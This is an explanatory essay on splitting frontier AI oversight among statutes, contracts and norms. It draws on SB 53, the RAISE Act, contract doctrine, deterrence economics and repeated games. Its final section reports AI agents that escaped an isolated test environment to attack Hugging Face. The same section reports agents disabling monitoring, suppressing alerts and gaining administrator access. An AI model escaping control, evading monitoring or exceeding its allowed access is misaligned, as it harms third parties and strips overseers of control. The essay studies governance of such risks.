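# Dividing AI safety oversight among statutes, contracts between developers and professional norms

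## Who oversees AI development, and three ways to bind a developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Overseeing such a company means setting rules for how it builds and uses its models, checking whether it follows them, and acting if it does not. Much of the time, the company does this itself. Governments, outside testers, business partners, employees and journalists each do part of the work, with very different powers.

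Laws need a more precise definition than "most capable", and they usually base it on computing power and money. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A state department must review these definitions annually because the thresholds may no longer identify the frontier a year later.

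A developer's staff have usually been working with a model for weeks or months before its public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4. For Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the gap was six weeks, from February 24, 2026, when staff had an early version, to April 7, when the company announced the model. In that period a model may have access to training systems, security controls and model weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make up the model), and some staff may work with variants that lack the usual safety filters. An employee could steal the weights or use the model to plan an attack. The model could also interfere with the tests meant to examine it.

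A rule that applies only from a model's release does not cover internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. A year later, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI all addressed internal use to some extent, the European provisions less explicitly than the American ones. All three leave developers wide discretion over what to report, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats that gap as the main obstacle to governing internal models.

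### The five oversight tasks

Oversight consists of five jobs, and different people can do each of them.

- Setting the standard: a developer's safety framework (its published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards) names the level of biological knowledge at which extra protections apply.
- Obtaining information: a developer in California reports a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.
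- Verifying the information: an auditor reads the company's records and interviews its staff to see whether a report is true.
- Deciding whether work may go on: someone with the authority to do so halts a training run or holds back a release.
- Sanctioning breaches: a state attorney general sues for a penalty.

Developers have kept the fourth job, deciding on release, mostly to themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that in other industries, and in guidance for AI, the results of a risk evaluation inform a decision about release. European rules also require a company to give its reasons for going ahead. In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering requiring government clearance before certain models could be released, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The executive order the president signed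 in June was milder. It invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release and leaves them in full control of when they ship, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026).

### Statute, contract and norm

A statute, a contract or a professional norm can impose any of these tasks on a developer. A statute is a rule that a legislature enacts. A contract is an exchange of promises that a court will enforce. A norm is a shared expectation of conduct that members of a group enforce through reputation, exclusion or conscience, without a court. The three differ in four respects.

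| | Statute | Contract | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rule? | A legislature | The parties, by agreeing to it | Nobody in particular; a group comes to expect the conduct |
| Whom does it bind? | Everyone its definitions cover, willing or not | The parties only | Members of the group, so far as the group's opinion matters to them |
| Who may enforce it? | Public authorities, and private people where the statute allows | Normally a party, in court | Anyone whose good opinion or business the developer needs |
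| What follows a breach? | Whatever the statute provides, such as a fine or a court order | Usually money for the other party's loss | Criticism, exclusion, lost business |

The enforcement row leaves out some variation in who can sue. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking the rules on safety frameworks and incident reports, but an employee who suffers retaliation for raising a safety concern can sue over that retaliation. A reader of any statute in this field therefore has to check who it allows to sue.

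Courts also make law. In the United States, they have built much of tort law, which makes people pay for wrongful harm to others, case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* (2015) explains that people choose their contractual obligations, whereas tort duties, such as a driver's duty of care to strangers, apply whether or not they agreed to them. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for a federal AI law, rests on the claim that this judge-made law already covers AI systems and needs no new liability statute for the next few years. Even if that is right, a tort suit for damages normally follows an injury. The threat of a suit gives developers a reason to be careful, but it does not require anyone to inspect a model beforehand.

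### What a contract gives, and to whom

American courts look for a bargain in which each side gives its promise in return for the other's promise or performance, a requirement lawyers call consideration. The terms must also be definite enough for a judge to tell whether someone has broken them and what the remedy should be, according to the Restatement, an influential summary of American contract law reproduced in *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017). A party that fails to do what it promised is in breach, with few exceptions, even if nobody was at fault.

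The usual remedy for breach of contract is to pay the other party what they would have gained from performance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021), a seller promises widgets for $4 to a buyer who expects to resell them for $10. If the seller does not deliver, he owes $6, or $10 if the buyer has already paid. This rule sometimes makes breach profitable. Suppose a seller has promised a widget for $10 to a buyer who values it at $15, and a third person offers $16. The seller can take the $16, pay the first buyer $5, and end up with $1 more than if he had kept his promise.

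A court can instead order the promisor to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and England treat this remedy as the exception. Dagan and Heller note in *Specific Performance* that common-law and civil-law countries disagree about how freely courts should grant it. Many people assume that a judge will make the other side perform. In the experiments in *Expecting Specific Performance*, that belief weakened once participants heard that courts sometimes award damages.

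The classic case on whether outsiders can enforce a contract arose from a fire in upstate New York. The Rensselaer Water Company had contracted with the city of Rensselaer to supply water, including water for fire hydrants at $42.50 a hydrant per year. According to the complaint, the company knew a building was on fire but failed to provide enough pressure, and the fire spread to a warehouse and destroyed it. The warehouse's owner sued the water company and lost. Cardozo (1928), in *Moch Co. v Rensselaer Water Co*, held that an outsider can sue on a contract like this only if the parties intended the promisor to answer to that outsider directly. The broad public benefit that every city contract provides was not enough. He was plainly worried about the scale of liability, because the company would in effect have insured the whole city against fire for a trivial fee. The U.S. Supreme Court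 had already ruled the same way in a similar case from South Carolina.

The parties to a contract can give outsiders rights under it. The textbook chapter *Third-Party Rights* explains that the parties can usually remove those rights until the outsider has sued, relied on the promise to her detriment, or agreed to it at a party's request.

The warehouse owner's tort claim also failed. Cardozo distinguished withholding a benefit, as the water company had done, from launching "a force or instrument of harm". A car maker that inspects carelessly and sells a dangerous car has launched a harm, and is liable even to people who never bought anything from it. Someone injured by a released model would argue that its developer is like the car maker, and would seem to have the stronger case. Someone who complains only that a developer broke its testing agreement with another company is much closer to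 the warehouse owner.

### Promises that are not contracts

A pledge is a public promise for which the company receives nothing enforceable in return. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, for instance, 16 AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". Such a document contains no bargain and often no term definite enough to break. A company can also state that it does not intend to be legally bound, which may by itself prevent a contract from forming. American law has one exception, promissory estoppel, which can make a promise binding if the company should have expected others to rely on it, they did rely on it, and injustice would otherwise result. Courts read the doctrine narrowly and seldom apply it.

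Companies also have internal policies for their staff, which management can change at any time without telling anyone. If a company publishes a policy as a commitment, outsiders can compare it with what the company does. California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that breaks its framework violates the statute and faces a civil penalty. The developer still writes the framework, though, and may weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

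Norms can bind companies or individuals. An industry norm is an expectation about companies. Publishing a safety framework began as one, and SB 53's preamble records that the major developers had adopted the practice but that some reported too little. A professional norm applies to individuals as members of an occupation. For example, an engineer may refuse to sign a report for a test she did not run, and that norm still applies to her when she changes employers.

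### One duty written three ways

Take a single duty: let an outside tester examine the model before release. Developer A skips the test.

Suppose first that a legislature has enacted the duty and requires the tester to file its report with a state office. The office can see that A has released a model and that no report has arrived. An employee may also tell the Attorney General, and if the statute copies SB 53's protections, A may not punish her for it. If the Attorney General sues, the penalty on California's present scale is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and a smaller share for any larger company. A federal discussion draft of June 2026 proposed $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), so a month-long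 breach could cost $30 million. Under either penalty, the model would stay on the market unless the legislature also gave a court or an agency the power to order its withdrawal.

No federal statute of this kind is in force yet. The federal draft would have required licensed auditors to check every six months whether each large developer was following its safety plan, but Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to outside assessment and to disclose, at each release, the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that used none can comply by reporting that, unless it promised an outside test in its own framework.

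The duty could also be written as a contract in which A and its competitor B each promise not to release a new model until a tester acceptable to both has had it for four weeks. Such an agreement would have to comply with antitrust law, which restricts deals between rivals that limit output. B learns of a breach if the contract obliges A to send it the tester's confirmation; otherwise B has to rely on rumor and guesswork. Only B can sue for breach. If B held back its own model for the four weeks and can prove that customers worth $20 million in profit went to A in the meantime, B can claim $20 million. If B had nothing ready to sell, its loss may be close to zero, although the danger to everyone else is the same. B could ask a judge to hold A to the four weeks, but it would have to learn of A's plans before the release. B may also prefer to skip its own test rather than sue. The public has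 no say in that choice, and anyone injured by A's model would have to sue in tort.

In the last version, the only constraint is a norm that serious developers let outsiders test a model before release. Practice has moved partway towards this. METR, an outside evaluation organisation, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its launch, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has begun signing voluntary testing agreements with developers. If A skips the test, the tester who expected to be asked may notice. So may anyone who reads the release report that California requires, in which case the norm depends on information supplied by a statute. Customers can switch to another developer, researchers can decline to work at A, and other developers can publicly criticise A for skipping the test. They might get an apology or a late test, but they cannot compel either.

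An engineer at A might refuse to approve the release. SB 53 would protect her from retaliation if she worked on managing these risks, had reasonable cause to believe that the company's conduct posed a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and reported this to a manager or the authorities. The law would not protect her for telling a newspaper, and it would not stop A from finding someone else to approve the release.

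## When statutes, contracts and norms are obeyed

In deciding whether to skip the outside test, Developer A would weigh the benefit of an earlier release against the risk of a fine, a lawsuit from its contract partner or a bad reputation among researchers. Scholars have studied how well each of these deterrents works in other settings, from burglary to cattle ranching, and their results give some idea of when a developer would comply.

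### Deterrence by fines

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1968), the standard economic account of obedience to law, assumes that a person breaks a law when he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in other ways. If the gain from the offense is Y, the probability of conviction is p and the fine is f, the offender ends up with Y − f with probability p and with Y otherwise. A company that cares only about its average result therefore breaks the law if Y is larger than p × f.

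Suppose a developer gains $100 million by releasing a model before a required test is complete, and the authorities catch one such breach in five. If the maximum penalty is $1 million, as in California, the expected cost of the breach is $0.2 million. Even if the authorities caught every breach, the cost would be only $1 million. The European Union ties its fines to turnover. A fine of 3% on a turnover of $40 billion is $1.2 billion, so the expected cost is $240 million, more than the developer gains. With a fine that large, the authorities would need to catch only slightly more than one breach in twelve to make early release unprofitable. If they caught one in five, the penalty of $1 million a day in the federal discussion draft would have to run for 500 days before the expected cost matched the developer's gain.

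On this arithmetic, a legislature can deter equally well with frequent small fines or rare large ones. Detection costs more than fines because it requires inspectors and prosecutors, while a fine only moves money from the offender to the public. Becker concluded that if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of conviction and an enormous fine. But he noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. The studies he cited, of seven felonies in American states, usually found that the probability of conviction had more effect than the severity of the punishment. Evidence about crimes like robbery and car theft is a poor guide to corporate decisions about AI models. Still, detection is a weak point for any rule about internal use of models, since few people outside the company can see a breach.

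A fine that just cancels the developer's gain also doesn't depend on how much damage the breach might do. When conviction is certain, Becker's formula sets the best fine at the harm to everyone else plus the cost of catching the offender. A developer facing that fine would release early only if its gain exceeded the public's loss.

### Rules in advance or liability afterwards

A legislature could instead leave release decisions unregulated and let victims sue. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. For a catastrophe involving an AI model, such as a power-grid attack that a model helped to plan, some of these considerations favor liability and others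 favor regulation.

Liability mostly makes better use of knowledge than regulation does, because a developer has studied its own model, while a regulator who writes one standard for everybody cannot fit it to each company. In Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), the regulator knows only the average risk, so the best uniform standard demands too much care from the safer companies and too little from the more dangerous ones. A company that expects to pay for the harm it does will match its care to its own risk. This advantage shrinks if the authorities know something that the companies do not, a case Shavell also modeled. For example, a government might have intelligence about who is trying to steal model weights.

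The injurer's ability to pay points strongly the other way. In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses the level of spending on care, x, that minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose an accident causes $1 trillion of harm, the developer has $100 billion in assets, and there is an even chance that someone sues. The developer can't pay more than its assets, so its expected payment is $50 billion, one twentieth of the harm. It will therefore spend on safety as if the harm were only $50 billion.

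The chance of escaping suit makes this worse. Shavell had in mind health and environmental damage, which can be hard to trace to a source or spread thinly over many people. The victims of a cyberattack may not know who carried it out, which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker could have managed without it. In principle, a court can correct for this by raising damages. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell 2008) explains that if injurers pay for a harm h only with probability q, damages of h/q restore the right incentive. In the example above, that would mean a judgment of $2 trillion against a company that owns $100 billion.

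Liability is slightly cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while inspectors must work continuously. But litigation is expensive, and Shavell cites estimates that its administrative costs equal or exceed the amount victims receive. Few companies train frontier models, so inspecting them would cost little compared with a trillion-dollar loss.

For the largest harms, liability seems to add little to regulation because a developer's assets would not cover the damages. In Shavell's model, when the threat of liability is weak enough, adding it to a well-chosen standard changes nothing. For harms that a large developer could pay for, such as a leak of customer data, combining regulation and liability usually works best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the fear of lawsuits leads the riskier companies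 to exceed it.

Liability also leaves some risk uncovered, because courts mostly apply a negligence rule, under which a company that took reasonable care pays nothing even if an accident follows. The company therefore has no financial reason to consider the remaining risk when it decides how many AI models to train. Shavell names research and development as an activity that courts would find difficult to include in the standard of care. Strict liability, which makes the injurer pay however careful it was, would give the company a reason to consider this risk, but only for harms its assets could cover.

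Legal scholars disagree about whether AI strengthens the case for setting rules in advance. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reports Matthew Scherer's argument that people may struggle to limit the harm from an AI system once it exists, but that this makes its development no harder to regulate beforehand. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) counters that AI systems behave in ways nobody predicted, which limits what advance rules can achieve, and calls for more attention to compensation after harm. Unpredictability is a good objection to detailed technical standards but a weaker one to a duty to test a model and report the results. It also does not address the shortage of assets to pay compensation.

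### What contracts leave out

Two developers who write their own contract can tailor its terms to their models, which a legislature cannot easily do, but they will still leave gaps. The economist Oliver Williamson, in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), assumed that people have limited foresight and that some of them will exploit a gap when they benefit from doing so. Oliver Hart, in *Firms, Contracts, and Financial Structure* (1995), gave three reasons why contracts remain incomplete: people find it hard to think of everything that might happen, to agree on what to do in each case, and to write down what they agreed in terms that a court could apply.

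Under the four-week testing agreement between A and B, A might release a heavily retrained version of an old model and deny that it is new, or give B a version without the tools that customers will get. B may be certain that A has cheated, perhaps because a former employee said so, and still be unable to prove it to a judge. Hart's theory distinguishes what the parties can observe from what they can verify to a court, and a court can enforce only terms that depend on verifiable facts. A promise to give a named tester access on a fixed date is therefore easier to enforce than a promise to test thoroughly, but A can keep the more precise promise and still defeat its purpose.

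In Hart's account, when something happens that a contract does not cover, the owner of the asset decides what to do. A developer owns its model weights and controls the computers it trains on, so the developer decides in most cases that a safety agreement does not cover. A partner that wants a say over a training run has to bargain for it beforehand, for example by obtaining the right to send in an inspector.

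Businesses routinely rely on incomplete contracts and seldom go to court over them. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Nearly all of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. One packaging manufacturer had audited several days' orders in each of four years and found that 59.5% to 75% of them, depending on the year, lacked agreed terms or any contract at all. Buyers expected to be free to cancel orders if they covered the seller's main expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to lost profit. When a problem arose, people telephoned each other. None of the purchasing agents and sales managers Macaulay asked about lawsuits had been involved in one that went through trial.

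Macaulay's explanation was that these firms had other ways to make each other perform. A customer could usually test whether a product was what he had ordered. A seller who disappointed a buyer lost later orders, and word spread through trade associations and country clubs. Some salesmen and purchasing agents had dealt with each other for 25 years. Williamson took these findings as evidence that firms settle more disputes by "private ordering" than in court (quoted in Klein 2013, *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*).

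The study was preliminary, and Macaulay warned that his sample might be biased. In a later reply to a critic, reproduced in *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, he cited researchers who had found much the same in very different places. The written terms do have some influence. *Shadow of the contract* (Lumineau and Malhotra, 2011) examined documents from 102 business disputes and found that the amount of detail in a contract affected how the firms tried to settle, and that some approaches cost more than others.

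Macaulay's firms were mostly buyers and sellers. Developers A and B compete for the same customers, so neither loses an order from the other by cheating, and neither can test the other's safety work as a buyer tests a machine part. A manufacturer that let a customer cancel an order gave up only its own profit, but if B overlooks a test that A skipped, the public bears the risk.

### Ranchers, diamond dealers and alpine villagers

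Some groups keep order with little help from courts. In *Order without Law* (1991), Robert Ellickson studied disputes over stray cattle in rural Shasta County, in northern California. The law made ranchers pay for damage their cattle did on unfenced land in some parts of the county, but generally not in others. Ellickson found that neighbors gave little weight to this difference and accepted throughout the county that owners were responsible for their animals. A resident who found a stray called its owner, who was expected to fetch it. People kept a rough mental tally of favors and damage, gossiped about neighbors who fell behind, and occasionally threatened to harm an animal whose owner ignored them.

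By contrast, insurers and lawyers handled collisions between cars and cattle on the highway, because the driver and the rancher were usually strangers and the losses were larger. Ellickson concluded that members of a close-knit group tend to develop norms that serve their common welfare in their everyday dealings with one another. By close-knit he meant that members have some power over each other and that news of how people behave travels easily. He did not claim that the norms would serve anyone outside the group.

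*Opting Out of the Legal System* (Lisa Bernstein, 1992) describes a more formal system among New York's diamond dealers. Dealers handed over valuable stones on trust. Members of their club agreed to take disputes to its arbitrators instead of a court. If a member did not pay an award, the club posted his default in its trading hall and told diamond exchanges abroad. A dealer whom nobody trusted could not stay in business for long, so even a large one-time gain from cheating was seldom worthwhile. The club could also ask a court to enforce an award, but it rarely needed to.

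Elinor Ostrom studied shared resources that anyone can overuse, such as pastures, forests and irrigation systems. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the Swiss village of Törbel, where a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for violations. Long-lived arrangements like this one had clear limits on what the resource included and who could use it. Users helped write the rules, someone accountable to them watched for breaches, and penalties started small and rose for repeat offenses. Users also had cheap ways to settle disputes and a government that let them organize.

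In all three settings, people expected to deal with each other again, could easily find out about breaches, and could punish them without losing much themselves. The victims were usually members of the group, so someone inside it had a reason to complain. Ostrom excluded cases in which the users could do major harm to outsiders or could form a cartel and move the market price, and both exclusions matter for AI.

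### When cooperation pays

Game theory gives an exact condition for the expectation of future dealings to keep two parties honest. Suppose A and B each decide, in every round of model releases, whether to test or to skip the test. They receive these payoffs:

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A skips | A gets 5, B gets 0 | 1 each |

In a single round, each developer does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and get 1 each. In the repeated version, the rounds have no fixed end. Both developers begin by testing, and if either ever skips, neither tests again. T is the payoff from skipping alone, R is the payoff to each when both test, and P is the payoff to each when both skip. The discount factor δ is how much a developer values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now.

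Testing forever is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Skipping brings T once and P in every later round, for a total of T + δP/(1 − δ). Testing is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would test, because testing is worth 30 in total and skipping the tests is worth only 14.

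If each round of a race has an even chance of being the last, perhaps because one developer could gain a lead that nobody can close, a payoff in the next round arrives only half the time. The effective discount factor then falls from 0.9 to 0.45, which is below the threshold, so both developers skip.

The calculation also assumes that B learns of a breach before the next round. If A can collect the payoff of 5 for two rounds before B finds out, the threshold rises to the square root of 0.5, about 0.71, and for three rounds it rises to the cube root, about 0.79. A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 would cheat if it could hide the breach for seven rounds.

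Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about secrecy with a richer model. Two firms choose how fast to develop while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, the longer those capabilities stay hidden, the bigger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival responds. This makes it harder to sustain pacing, in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up.

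Their model also shows that cooperation can survive the prospect of the race ending. In the example above, the race had an even chance of ending whatever the developers did. Suppose instead that this chance arises only after someone has skipped a test. Continued testing is still worth 30, while skipping is worth about 5.8, so a developer that values its future would test. Fudenberg and Koh find that, when strategies depend only on the current state of the race, firms race if the danger is low, keep pacing if it is high, and may do either in between. These results apply to two profit-maximizing firms, and nobody has measured which range the real industry is in.

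There is little evidence about how people behave in an AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where unsafe development paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps per round instead of one, but raised the player's risk of a setback. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The preregistered predictions failed. Players did not act more safely when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of an unsafe choice was an unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose the unsafe option more often, but the statistical support for this was weaker. Individuals playing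 for small stakes differ from company boards, but their response to an opponent's last move is consistent with the theory of repeated games.

### Where AI developers fit

Frontier developers meet some of these conditions. The developers are few, they know who the others are, and they release models often enough to respond to one another. A breach that shows up in a public release is fairly easy to see. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about the small number of companies, but adds that they would still have to pay to negotiate and verify each agreement.

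Other conditions hold less well. Developers cannot see what their rivals are training or using internally, whereas a villager could count the cows on a summer pasture. They also cannot expel a rival from the market the way the diamond club could expel a dealer, and jointly refusing to deal with one might break antitrust law. Their remaining threat is to race in return, which hurts the developer that carries it out and increases the danger for everyone else. Even that threat deters much less if the rival believes that the next model could decide the race.

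Most of the people a model might injure are outside the group of developers. Suppose that in the repeated game every skipped test also causes the public a loss of 100. The developers' payoffs are still 5, 3 and 1, and the threshold is still 0.5, because neither company bears the public's loss. Fudenberg and Koh likewise count only the firms' own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to support if the firms took some of society's losses into account. Cooperation can even increase the danger. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism*, companies that cooperate develop faster, and the expected damage rises unless a fee makes them pay for the added risk. Developers could keep an agreement that increases the danger to the public as faithfully as the ranchers kept theirs.

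A fine can make developers take account of part of the public's loss. If each skipped test costs a developer 1 in expected penalties, T falls to 4 and P to 0, and the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.25. Both developers would then keep testing even if each round had a 50% chance of being the last.

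## California's frontier AI law and its lawsuit against OpenAI

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large AI models, and asked a working group to recommend a better approach. A year later he signed SB 53, which Jenner & Block, in *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), called the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The law took effect in January 2026. That July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two much older laws.

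### What SB 53 requires

The law applies some of its duties to every developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, and all of them to large developers, defined as those that also have more than $500 million in revenue.

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large developers | Review it yearly; publish any material change within 30 days |
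| Publish a report on each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add their risk assessments | At or before release |
| Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Send the same office summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
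| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Always, with an exception for reasonable statements in good faith |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

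A critical safety incident is one of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

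SB 53 protects the employees who manage these risks from retaliation when they report a danger to the public or a violation of the law, and developers cannot use confidentiality agreements to stop them from reporting. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass the reports to their directors every quarter.

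Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. A member of the public can report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services but cannot sue the developer over it. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to.

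### How a company policy becomes a legal duty

Without a statute like SB 53, a safety framework is a pledge, which contract law seldom enforces. Consumer protection law forbids companies to mislead the public, but anyone who sues under it has to show that the company's assurances were misleading. Under SB 53, it is enough to show that the company broke its framework. For example, if Developer A's framework says "We monitor every test of a model with advanced hacking skills around the clock," an unmonitored test of such a model would break it.

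1. SB 53 requires A to have a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. A can't avoid the issue by publishing nothing.
2. A chooses to promise round-the-clock monitoring. The statute doesn't ask for it.
3. A's staff run such a test over a weekend with nobody watching.
4. A has now failed to follow its own framework, which is a violation of SB 53 even if the test goes smoothly.
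5. The Attorney General learns of this, perhaps from an employee, and sues. He has to prove that the framework contained the promise, that it covered this test, and that A broke it.

The state doesn't need to show that anyone gave A something in return for the promise, relied on it, or suffered a loss. If A had also falsely announced that it was following its framework, that statement could be a second violation.

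A could avoid all this by dropping the monitoring promise from its framework before running the test. No state office has to approve a new framework, and SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety for one. A developer also has 30 days after a change to publish it, so A could drop the promise on March 1, run the unmonitored test on March 2, and tell the public on March 31.

Some things make this harder. The old text still governs whatever A did before the change, so a company cannot excuse an accident by rewriting its policy afterward. A must publish its reasons along with the new version, and journalists and rivals can compare the two texts. A also may not mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. However, these are mostly pressures of reputation, and a company can lawfully lower its standards if it is willing to say so openly. It can also write the framework vaguely from the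 start, since a commitment like "We monitor tests as appropriate" would be very hard to break.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the version the legislature originally passed. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

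The higher penalty for repeat offenses resembles the rising fines that Ostrom found in long-lived village arrangements, but $3 million is still small next to a gain of $100 million from an early release. The shorter deadline seems more useful, because agents can do a lot of damage in 15 days and an early report gives other organizations time to check their own systems. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, too late for the events of July 2026.

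### The attack on Hugging Face

CBS News reported in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents running on the models got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents took part, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

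OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to July 11–13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, although the agents were running on OpenAI's own systems. It concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day.

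It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of this, even though a developer losing control of models that then hack another company looks like exactly what the law is about. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, and the only harm reported so far is access to systems and data. The category for catastrophic risks that materialize requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That leaves the fourth category, deception of the developer. OpenAI might argue that its agents escaped without deceiving it, or that the escape did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could reply that an autonomous cyberattack by hundreds of agents is good evidence of such a risk.

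If OpenAI owed a report, it would have been due by August 4, 15 days after July 20. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so an outsider can't use a public records request to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

A later disclosure fits the fourth category better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

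### The attorney general's case

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Attorney General's Office announced the subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which described a broader inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI's models. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

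The state's central argument is that the attack was foreseeable. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, but deliberately tested versions without the safeguards it put on released ones. He alleges that OpenAI ran these versions without proper oversight in an environment with known weaknesses, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computers.

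Bonta also alleges that the attack was one of many. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. The state describes several other intrusions, including one in June in which an OpenAI agent allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. It also alleges that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

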